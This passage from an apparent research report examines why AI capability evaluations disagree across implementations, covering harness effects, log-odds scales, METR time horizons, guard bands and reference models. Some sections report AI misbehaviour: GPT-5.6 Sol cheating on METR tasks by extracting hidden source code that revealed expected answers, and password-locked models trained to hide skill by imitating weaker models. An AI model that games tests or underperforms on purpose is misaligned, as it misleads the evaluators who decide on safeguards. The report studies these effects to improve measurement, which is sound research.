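Evaluators can also disagree when one tries to repeat the other's work exactly. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, built a common format for evaluation results and used it to check published HELM records. They re-ran three models of about 7 billion parameters (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon) on fourteen benchmarks, following HELM's recipes. They could match questions by content in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and they counted how often the official and new runs gave a matched question the same score.

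All three failures came from Entity-Matching, a test in which a model decides whether two listings describe the same product. The official and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but they had no questions in common. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the product pairs in a different order, so the same random seed selected different ones. Matching the questions by number would have hidden this, and the two averages would have looked like results from the same test.

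A second mismatch affected Pythia on a reasoning benchmark. The official records contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the new run contained real answers and had a low but nonzero score. HELM's recipe stops the model at the first line break, and every answer in the official run began with one, so HELM deleted everything after it. The two runs used different serving software. The result records did not show this, so Batzner and colleagues had to find it out from HELM's code and other files.

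On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and new scores matched about 92% of the time for all three models. Here the recipe tells the model to answer with some randomness, so two perfect repetitions would also differ. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

The two runs would agree 90.5% of the time on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, but only 50% of the time on one that it gets right half the time. The runs also differed in how many answers they stored per question, with one in the official files and five in the new ones. After accounting for all these causes, Batzner and colleagues still could not fully explain some of the changed answers, mostly from Pythia.

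These models are old and small, but Batzner and colleagues also collected results for stronger ones. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, an agent leaderboard had run two of Anthropic's models in two harnesses:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

The newer model looks worse in one harness and far better in the other. The percentages are consistent with a test of 45 tasks, where chance could explain a 9-point gap but is unlikely to explain a 36-point one. Harness effects of this size are therefore not limited to small models, but they do not always occur. On another benchmark, CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in two harnesses and 36.6% in a third.

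### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Published material allows fewer such comparisons for dangerous capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the criteria of McCaslin and colleagues. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion independently. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti then discussed the results and invited the companies to object.

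This audit of reporting shows why readers cannot work out from the three companies' reports how far their scores would differ for the same model, but it does not measure the difference itself. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues compared, eight were fully met by at least one report and seven were not even partially met by any. No report described the elicitation in full or gave an example question.

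The audit also found that the reports used the same name for different tests. All three include a form of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI and Google used an early version with a slightly different set of questions, and asked the model to choose one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to choose every correct answer, which is considerably harder. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, also appeared in several forms. OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in one part, ProtocolQA, into open ones. OpenAI explained this change clearly in its report, but was less explicit about how the easier format affected VCT results.

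SecureBio later tested two of OpenAI's models itself, which gives a direct comparison between two organisations:

| Model | OpenAI, one correct answer | SecureBio, all correct answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% | 24 |
| o3 | 59% | 44% | 15 |

If a company had set a threshold of 50%, both models would have been above it on OpenAI's figures and below it on SecureBio's. OpenAI's figures also show no improvement from o1 to o3, while SecureBio's show a gain of 9 points. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling and so no longer distinguished the models.

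The answer format probably explains much of the gap, since a model that recognises one correct statement may still miss another. But the questions also differed slightly, and the two organisations may have used different prompts or settings, so the table does not show how much each difference contributed. It also does not show which organisation's scores better reflect the models' ability to help with dangerous virology. Comparing OpenAI's 59% with the human experts' score would make the models look better relative to the experts than they were, because the experts took the harder version.

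### What tests with answer keys can tell about the rest

Almost all of these figures, including the two sets of VCT scores, come from tests with answer keys. The most systematic measurements, by Li and colleagues and by Batzner and colleagues, come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Only VCT and the cyber tests concern dangerous capabilities. The institutes in the cyber exercise shared a set-up, so the exercise could not show the full difference between independent implementations.

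The other strand of the institutes' third exercise deals with scoring without an answer key. Singapore ran two models as agents on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Native speakers and two other language models then judged from the transcripts whether the agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. In one typical disagreement, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification. The humans failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some automatic judges passed it because it had not finished. The humans could see the automatic verdicts while they worked, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

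The automatic judges were usually too lenient, but the direction of their errors could change with the subject. In Farsi, one judge was too lenient in 65.4% of its disagreements with the humans on fraud and too strict in 7.7%. On leaks, it was too lenient in 42.6% and too strict in 55.6%. The two judges together disagreed with the humans in about 18% of fraud cases and 32% of leak cases. If this judge's disagreement rates were similar, its pass rate would be roughly 10 points higher than the humans' on fraud and 4 points lower on leaks. The exercise used one implementation to test how safely agents behave, so it shows how much the grader can affect results but not how far two evaluators' capability scores would differ.

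The evidence indicates that competent evaluators can get results 20 points apart under the same test name. It does not show the typical gap, because researchers chose many of these settings and cases to find out how large the effect could be. It also does not justify applying the same figures to tests without answer keys.

Disagreement on those tests could be larger, because an evaluator has to write a rubric and choose a grader as well as make the usual decisions about prompts and budgets. Human and automatic judges disagreed in the third exercise, which suggests that these extra choices matter. But disagreement could also be smaller in some respects. A human or a language model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, which would remove some of the parsing errors that affected GSM8K. Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. When Li and colleagues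 tested larger Qwen and Yi models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, the spread between four configurations shrank to a few points on ToxiGen and XSTest, but on TruthfulQA and BBQ it stayed as wide or grew. Without measurements, nobody can say which effect is stronger.

### A study that would measure the effect

To measure the typical disagreement, several independent evaluators would have to test the same frozen models with their own implementations. They should fix their methods in advance, and the organiser should publish their first results. In the GSM8K pilot, the institutes' scores looked much closer after they had corrected the errors. Evaluators who work alone cannot correct one another, so the first results are a better guide to how far their scores normally differ.

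If every evaluator tests every model several times, a statistician can divide each score into parts:

score = average + model effect + evaluator effect + combination effect + random error

The evaluator effect is the amount by which one evaluator's scores are higher or lower for all models. The combination effect is the further difference specific to one evaluator and one model, for example because a harness suits that model unusually well. Repeated runs are needed to separate the combination effect from random error.

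If six evaluators each tested five models three times on the 39-task edition of Cybench that Kassianik and colleagues used, with their usual limit of $2.10 per run, usage would cost at most about $7,400. But six evaluators are too few to estimate precisely how much evaluators differ. If the standard deviation of their evaluator effects is 8 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 5 to 20 points, assuming a normal distribution and ignoring random error. With 20 evaluators, it would run from about 6 to 12. More runs by the same six would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of evaluators.

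The study would need at least one test without an answer key, such as writing a laboratory plan. For that test, the evaluators should also exchange transcripts, under suitable security, and grade one another's. This would separate disagreement between graders from differences in prompts, tools, tasks or budgets. Experts could grade a random sample without knowing which evaluator produced each transcript, to check whether all the graders are too lenient or too strict.

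## Whether the disagreement changes with the level of capability

Most comparisons between implementations involve a few models of similar strength, so they do not show whether a 20-point gap between two evaluators would stay the same for a much weaker or stronger model. If it did, one reference model would be enough to correct it, but there are good reasons to expect the gap to change.

### Why a steady advantage looks uneven in percentages

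A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a better harness has little room to raise a score that is already near the top. Statisticians often convert such bounded quantities to log-odds. If p is the success rate, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has about 2.9, and 5% has about −2.9. The scale has no limit in either direction. Solving the equation for p gives the logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens at both ends:

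p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose a harness adds one unit of log-odds for every model, which multiplies the odds by e, or 2.72. For a model with a 5% success rate, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.143 and the success rate to 12.5%. For a model at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 2.72 and the success rate to 73%. For a model at 95%, the odds rise from 19 to 51.6 and the success rate to 98%. The same change in log-odds adds 7.5 percentage points for the weak model, 23 for the middle one and 3 for the strong one. In general, a small gain of δ units adds about δ × p(1 − p) to a success rate of p, and p(1 − p) is largest at 50%.

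Harnesses can also differ in slope, meaning how fast success rises with ability. In an invented example, a planning harness gives the model a plan but stops it after a fixed number of steps. Weak models do better in this harness, but strong models lose more from the early stop than they gain from the plan. If x is a model's log-odds in a simple harness, its log-odds in the planning harness are 0.5 + 0.5x. The table also includes a uniform harness, in which every model's log-odds are x + 1.

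| Model | Simple harness | Other harness | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.7% | Uniform: 11.9% | +7.2 | +1 |
| Middle | 50.0% | Uniform: 73.1% | +23.1 | +1 |
| Strong | 95.3% | Uniform: 98.2% | +2.9 | +1 |
| Weak | 4.7% | Planning: 26.9% | +22.2 | +2 |
| Middle | 50.0% | Planning: 62.2% | +12.2 | +0.5 |
| Strong | 95.3% | Planning: 88.1% | −7.2 | −1 |

With the uniform harness, the changes in the gap are an artefact of the percentage scale and disappear in log-odds. With the planning harness, they remain in log-odds, and the gap changes sign where the two curves cross, at a success rate of 73%. No scale that keeps scores in the same order can remove a crossing, although log-odds are also a convention and another scale might make an uneven gap look even. A company that sets its threshold in percent has to account for both kinds of change, because even the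 artefact can move a model across the threshold.

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much converting to log-odds matters. Between low and maximum reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter harness's lead over the Standard harness shrank by more than half in percentage points. In log-odds, it fell by only about a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 units. Even that fall is doubtful, since the lead was 6.7 units at high effort. The lead was larger there mainly because the Provider Adapter score was 99.9% instead of about 98.5%, and log-odds magnify tiny differences near the ends of the scale. The conversion is only a rough check because ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency, not plain success.

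### Tests with tasks of different difficulty

A test score is an average over easy and hard tasks, which can hide the effect of a harness. For example, a model that solves each task in one half of a test 95% of the time and each task in the other half 5% of the time scores 50% on average. If a harness adds one unit of log-odds on every task, the two rates rise to 98% and 12.5%, but the average rises to only 55%, a gain of just 0.2 units. An evaluator has to analyse the results task by task to recover the full unit.

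Item response theory, which examiners use for tests such as the GRE, provides a way to do this. It gives each model an ability, and gives each task a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

An analyst can compare harnesses by fitting a constant for each harness and a second term that lets the harness's effect vary with the model's ability. If the second term is zero, the harness affects weak and strong models equally.

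*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the basic theory to 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It found three broad abilities instead of one, so a single "level" may not describe a model well. A harness that appears to favour strong models might really favour one of several skills. The difficulty and discrimination values also came from a particular group of models, and Rivera and colleagues say that new settings and future models will need their own calibration. A new harness is a new setting, and it may change the difficulty of some tasks much more than others. Removing web search, for example, makes some tasks impossible without affecting others.

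Real harnesses can affect models evenly or unevenly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in a general-purpose harness and in others, most of them built for a particular benchmark. They worked in log-odds to allow for the limits of the percentage scale. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised harness consistently made models more accurate. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, switching harness improved some models and hurt others.

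A harness may help some models more than others because it suits one company's models, rather than because the models differ in capability. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that good harnesses help expensive models more than cheap ones, but they say their data cannot show it. METR (2026) found no significant difference between Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop, or between GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. In preliminary measurements, however, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Comparing one model from each company cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of how each company trained its model.

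### Why agreement means little at the bottom and the top

Like laboratory instruments, capability tests have a detection limit, below which they cannot distinguish a low success rate from zero. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a test, with one run each, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its average success rate is below about 7%.

Two evaluators can agree on a score of zero even though their harnesses differ greatly. Suppose a model's success rate on every task is 0.1% in the first harness and 2% in the second, a gap of about three units of log-odds. If each evaluator runs 40 tasks, both will report zero successes about 43% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying would need an average of 1,000 attempts to succeed once with the first harness and 50 with the second.

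At high capability levels, tests saturate. The best models solve nearly everything, so the scores stop separating them. Faulty tasks lower this ceiling. If 2% of tasks are impossible, a model with log-odds of 4 on the rest scores 96.2% and one with log-odds of 6 scores 97.8%, a difference of less than one task in 40. METR (2026) gives an extreme example in which faulty tasks cap every model's score at 98%, so the measured length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time is zero for every model.

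The loss of information is gradual. With n tasks of equal difficulty and one run of each, the standard error of a model's log-odds is approximately:

1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

For 40 tasks, this is about 0.3 at a success rate of 50%, 0.7 at 95% and 1.6 at 99%. Agreement between two evaluators is therefore much better evidence when the model succeeds about half the time. Scores on a test for dangerous capabilities may be near 50% only briefly, with early models failing nearly every task and later ones solving nearly all of them.

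### METR's time horizon under new tasks and software

METR's time horizon is the best-documented case of a measurement that changed with its implementation. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the length of tasks that it has not timed. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

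log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope of its curve. A harness that adds δ units of log-odds multiplies the horizon by e^(δ/β). With a slope of 0.6, one unit makes a horizon 5.3 times as long, whether it was five minutes or five hours. Horizons therefore avoid the artefact of the percentage scale. If a revision changes two models' horizons by very different percentages, the cause must be something else, such as the tasks, the slopes or chance.

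In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the Inspect package. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could easily cheat. It then measured 14 models again, including these seven:

| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
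| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for the weakest models and rose for the others, so the difference between the two implementations changed sign. The difference did not keep growing with capability, since the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose much less than the one for GPT-5. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131, making progress look faster.

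Chance accounts for some of this. The intervals are wide (110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's old horizon), and the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. But those intervals include the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. Most tasks stayed the same, so the intervals overstate the role of chance in this comparison.

METR also ran three models on both sets of tasks in both kinds of software, which helps to separate the two causes. The horizons are again in minutes:

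| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Running the new tasks instead of the old ones in Vivaria lowered GPT-4o's horizon by about a third, left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged and raised o3's by about a quarter. The direction of these changes is the same in Inspect. METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

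The effect of changing the software showed no such pattern. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, but the estimate for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. The best evidence that disagreement changes with capability therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and it is based on three models with overlapping intervals. METR made all of these measurements itself, and two separate organisations might differ more.

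### How analysis and scoring changed the same results

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical analysis without any new runs. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026). The error lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose most tasks take about an hour, so the data fix each curve firmly at that point. A strong model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, which is log-odds of 2.2. If its true slope is 0.8, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, is about 16 hours. With a slope of 0.7, the horizon is 23 hours. A weak model that succeeds on 10% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 3.9 minutes with the steeper slope and 2.6 minutes with the flatter one. Underestimating the slope therefore makes the strong model look stronger and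 the weak one weaker.

Correcting it cut recent models' horizons at 50% reliability by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. At 80% reliability, the effect was larger for the earlier models. How the disagreement varies with capability can therefore differ even between two summaries of the same runs.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis also matter most for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to show where their curves fall. METR tried several alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours:

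- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. For most other models the change was within 10%.
- Replacing its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes cut the horizon to 9 hours. Better results gave a lower estimate because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit the failures on easy tasks.
- A correction for errors in the estimated lengths of tasks suggested a reduction of 25–40%, though with great uncertainty. The same correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

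The treatment of cheating had a much larger effect in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
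| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, but a model that never cheats would get the same horizon under all three rules. The gap therefore depends on how often a model cheats, which need not rise with its capability. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the cheating rate. It does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it regards all values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

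### Guard bands around a threshold

Uncertainty matters most near a threshold, as the pass/fail flip rates of Li and colleagues showed. Industrial inspectors have a standard way to handle borderline cases, set out in JCGM 106, an international guide that the legal metrology organisation OIML republished as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide covers cases such as a limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water, where a reading of 9.8 may not be enough to show compliance.

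Inspectors can require readings to stay within a stricter limit than the actual one. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024), from the calibration company Morehouse, defines the guard band as the interval between the two limits.

In an invented example, a company must add safeguards to any model with a true level of 60 or more. Its readings have a standard uncertainty of 4, so the expanded uncertainty, which is twice as large, is 8. With a guard band of 8 points, only a reading below 52 counts as below the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the company knew little about the model beforehand, the guide gives the probability that the true level is under the threshold T as:

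probability = Φ((T − y) / u)

Here y is the reading, u is the standard uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reading of 52 gives Φ(2), or 98%. A reading of 59 gives Φ(0.25), or 60%. A company that only compared readings with 60 would therefore leave this second model without extra safeguards despite a 40% chance that it needed them. A reading above 68 is strong evidence that a model is over the threshold. Between 52 and 68, the company could test further or add the safeguards as a precaution.

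The width of the band depends on how much risk the company accepts. If it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model at the limit, it needs a band of 1.64 × 4, or 6.6 points. A wider band clears fewer dangerous models but restricts more harmless ones. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), another edition of the same guide, calls the risk of clearing a dangerous model the consumer's risk and the risk of restricting a harmless one the producer's risk. For dangerous capabilities, the public bears much of the first risk and the developer most of the second, so the developer has a reason to prefer a narrow band.

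A guard band does not protect against a bias that nobody has noticed. The guide assumes that readings have already been corrected for every known significant systematic error. Suppose a harness lowers every model's score by one unit of log-odds. A model with a true level of 5% would score 1.9%, and an evaluator who checked the harness only on this model might consider a band of 8 points generous. But a model with a true level of 60% would score 36%, far below the limit of 52, and the company would confidently clear it. To set the band, evaluators need to know the bias near the threshold, which they cannot learn from weak reference models.

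### When the tests stop short of the danger

A guard band helps only if the tests can register the capability in the first place. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when they cannot. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of a model's danger. The tests have a detection rate k at each level, and none gives a false alarm. If k is constant, the chance that a model at level y has crossed the threshold without any test showing it is:

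e^(−k(y − 5))

Bova and colleagues compare a high detection rate with one a quarter as large, and their results correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5. If models advance by one level per step, the average delay in detecting a crossing is 0.5 steps with the high rate and 1.5 with the low one. The chance of having missed the crossing by the top of the scale is almost zero with the high rate and about 8% with the low one.

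They then let both rates drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had built harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the better evaluator and 40% for the worse one. If the threshold is above level 6, both evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Putting all the effort into tests above level 6 doesn't solve the problem either, because evaluators then learn little about models that are approaching the threshold.

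In Bova and colleagues' equations, evaluators can also move closer to agreement while both become less accurate. The better evaluator underestimates an AI model at level 6 by 0.5 levels on average, and the worse one by 1.9. At level 10, the average underestimates are 3.6 and 4.6, so the gap between the evaluators narrows from 1.4 levels to 1.

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real tests. The assumption of no false alarms is optimistic, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows. But real test suites do have fewer tasks at the highest difficulty levels. Even after its expansion, METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for five of them.

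### Data that would show range dependence

There is very little published evidence on this question for dangerous capabilities. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the gap between OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores was smaller for o3 than for the weaker o1. The gap also narrows in log-odds, from about 1.0 for o1 to 0.6 for o3, so the narrowing is not just an artefact of using percentages. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the two versions of the test also differed.

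A proper study would run many frozen models, from weak to strong, through at least two complete harnesses on the same tasks. It would need some tasks that each model solves about half the time, because results of 0% or 100% cannot show how large the gap between harnesses is. The evaluators should publish results for every task and run so that others can fit the item response model with its extra term for each harness.

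The number of models can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose five models with log-odds of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 each make 120 attempts in each of two harnesses. If the attempts are independent and the models' levels are known, the standard error of the difference in slope between the harnesses is about 0.12, small enough to detect a difference of 0.5, as in the planning example. But if the gap between the harnesses also varies from model to model for reasons unrelated to capability, with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the standard error rises to about 0.2. Using four times as many models would halve that error, while making more attempts would barely reduce it.

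The models should include several from the same developer that differ in capability, so that analysts can separate the effect of capability from that of how well a model suits a harness. Evaluators could also weaken a single model in steps, for example by reducing its reasoning effort, and check whether the gap between harnesses stays constant, much as laboratories dilute a sample to test for parallelism. This would be easier than finding many models, but a strong model with less time to reason may not fail in the same way as a weak one.

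For tests without an answer key, experts who check the graders should include plans from weak, middling and strong models. If an automatic grader scores weak plans too high and unusual but valid plans from strong models too low, its bias will change sign between weak and strong models, even when every evaluator uses the same harness.

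## Whether a reference can have a known value without ground truth

The calibration round described earlier used three reference models with invented assigned values of 20, 50 and 80. The organiser of a real round would need a source for these values. People who want the capability defined first think it is too early even to look for one.

### The case for defining the capability first

A "dangerous capability in biology" could mean the ability to answer virologists' questions, to write a protocol that experts accept, or to help a novice complete the laboratory work. These are different quantities, so a model may do well on one and badly on another. Suppose ten evaluators calibrate their tests of written protocols until their scores agree to within one point. If novices fail mainly because they cannot keep cells alive, the scores are a poor measure of the danger, and their close agreement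 may lead people to trust them too much.

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that such mistakes become harder to see over time. A benchmark's designer has to decide what counts as evidence of a capability, and those decisions contain a theory of what the capability is. Developers then optimise for the benchmark, and researchers come to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark measures. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working once it becomes a target, assumes that the intended target stays the same. Kalaitzidis makes the stronger claim that the intended target changes to fit the measure, so nobody has an independent idea of the capability that would let them notice the gap.

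Kalaitzidis's remedy is to start from the claim about a capability, work out what a system would need for the claim to be true, and check that the benchmark can distinguish such a system from one that gets the same score another way. His only worked example is a proposal for AI systems that learn autonomously. His argument fits dangerous capabilities imperfectly because he wants tests that detect the mechanism behind a performance, and a model that breaks into a company's network does the same harm even if it relied on shallow pattern-matching. Safety depends on whether the performance carries over from the test to a real target.

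Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a low score on a test task is reassuring only if a model that fails the task cannot succeed at the dangerous one. The inference fails if the model has another way to cause the harm. For example, a model that fails at contest puzzles might still get into a network by writing convincing emails to the staff. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. They do not argue against calibration, but calibrating a test against reference models would not justify the assumption that a model that fails the test cannot succeed at the dangerous task.

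Supporters of shared references can reply that agreement is separate from validity and sometimes comes first. The older HbA1c scale, which laboratories had tied to a large clinical trial, guided diabetes treatment before the IFCC defined the measurand. A common scale also makes validity easier to study, because researchers can combine results from many evaluators. This is a good answer to the charge that calibration is premature, but supporters who give it must accept that a shared value may not be true, and their argument depends on someone eventually doing the equivalent of the clinical trial.

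### Building a model to a known level

An organiser could know a reference model's level by having created it. A researcher used this approach to check the Animal Harm Benchmark 2.0, which its authors have since renamed ANIMA, according to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*. The benchmark asks a model 26 questions, such as whether fish feel pain, and a language model judges how well the answers take animals into account. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less risk to animals. The benchmark measures a propensity (what a model tends to do), not a capability.

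The researcher made four variants of an open model, Qwen3-32B. Two received a standing instruction, one to be an antispeciesist, who rejects discrimination against animals, and the other to be an orthodox Cartesian dualist, who regards animals as machines without minds. The researcher trained the other two on a narrow set of statements to answer as if they had received one of these instructions, aiming to shift their behaviour only slightly. The researcher then ran the benchmark 20 times on each variant and on the unmodified model.

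| Version of Qwen3-32B | Expected score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed dualist | 0 | 0.56 |
| Trained dualist | Same as unmodified | Nearly the same as unmodified |
| Unmodified | Between about 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Trained antispeciesist | Slightly above unmodified | 0.82 |
| Instructed antispeciesist | 1 | 0.84 |

The benchmark ranked the versions correctly and even detected the small effect of the antispeciesist training, but the gaps between their scores were wrong. The unmodified model scored 82% of the way from the lowest result to the highest, although it praised a pigskin jacket and showed concern for animals in response to only one of 12 trial prompts. The model trained to be antispeciesist scored closer to the model instructed to be antispeciesist than to the unmodified model, even though the training had clearly changed only 4 of the 12 answers and the instruction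 had changed 11.

The researcher expected the instructed dualist to score 0, but it scored 0.56. The benchmark may be too generous, or the instructed dualist may not have been at the bottom of the scale, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Nor did the models always turn out as the researcher intended. An instruction to be "a speciesist chatbot" made the model somewhat more considerate of animals. The dualist training was supposed to make the model worse than the unmodified version, but the researcher read its answers, found no reliable difference and changed the expected score before running the benchmark. The "known" levels therefore rested on one person's reading of a few answers, which is good enough for ranking very different models but not for assigning numbers.

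*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses a similar design to check a scoring rubric. It gives one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five different instructions that should produce a known ranking, and tests whether the rubric reproduces that ranking. The paper does this because judges that share a bias can "agree on a useless signal".

A related proposal is to adapt mutation testing from software engineering, in which programmers deliberately insert bugs into a program and count how many their tests catch. An evaluator would train models to have a particular fault at different strengths, such as flattering the user in 5% to 50% of answers, and record how often the evaluation detects it. If the evaluation caught 12 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. The rate applies only to faults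 that somebody thought of planting, and those may be easier to find than the ones that arise in ordinary training.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

Instructions can make a model behave badly or pretend to be weak, but they cannot give it a skill it lacks. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found a way to build a reference for capability. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The score with the password shows how much skill is hidden, and an evaluator who does not know the password can try to recover it. The share recovered is:

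share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked and 60% with the password, an evaluator who gets it to 50% without the password has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%. Nobody could calculate this for an ordinary model, because its upper score is unknown.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the skill by further training. When the task required long answers, training on a single good example often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on answers from a weaker model left the score below the ceiling, no matter how many they used. When explaining errors in code, the models stayed well below the ceiling even with good examples.

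Password-locked models are a poor way to compare ordinary harnesses, because an evaluator who changes only the prompts and tools would probably never find the password. The upper figure is also a test score from one prompt format, and a better harness might exceed it. It is a known value for how much a method should recover on that test, but it does not show whether the skill would cause harm.

Training a behaviour into a model can also make the model worse in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied models that researchers had given a hidden rule or quirk. In one set, the original training had reduced the quality of ordinary conversation to 85.7% of the unmodified model's. The set's written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means that a judge cannot tell it from the unmodified model's. Both figures improved significantly when Wang and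 colleagues trained in the same rules with a different method.

They also compared two models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that each displayed a planted quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. Across 19 models from that collection, one technique for reading a quirk from a model's internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Two references that show a planted quirk equally often can therefore give different readings, as can blood samples with the same concentration that a producer has processed differently.

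Wang and colleagues limit the damage by mixing the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

mixed weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained model. An organiser could use values in between to make a graded series, like a laboratory's dilutions. But unlike diluting a sample by half, setting q to 0.5 doesn't necessarily halve the behaviour, so someone would still have to measure the level at each step.

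### What evaluators can settle by consensus

If nobody can build a reference to a known level, several evaluators could measure an existing model and adopt their average as its value. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between evaluators, but leaves the errors they share. Evaluators use many of the same tools, including public task sets, the Inspect package and a few language models used as graders.

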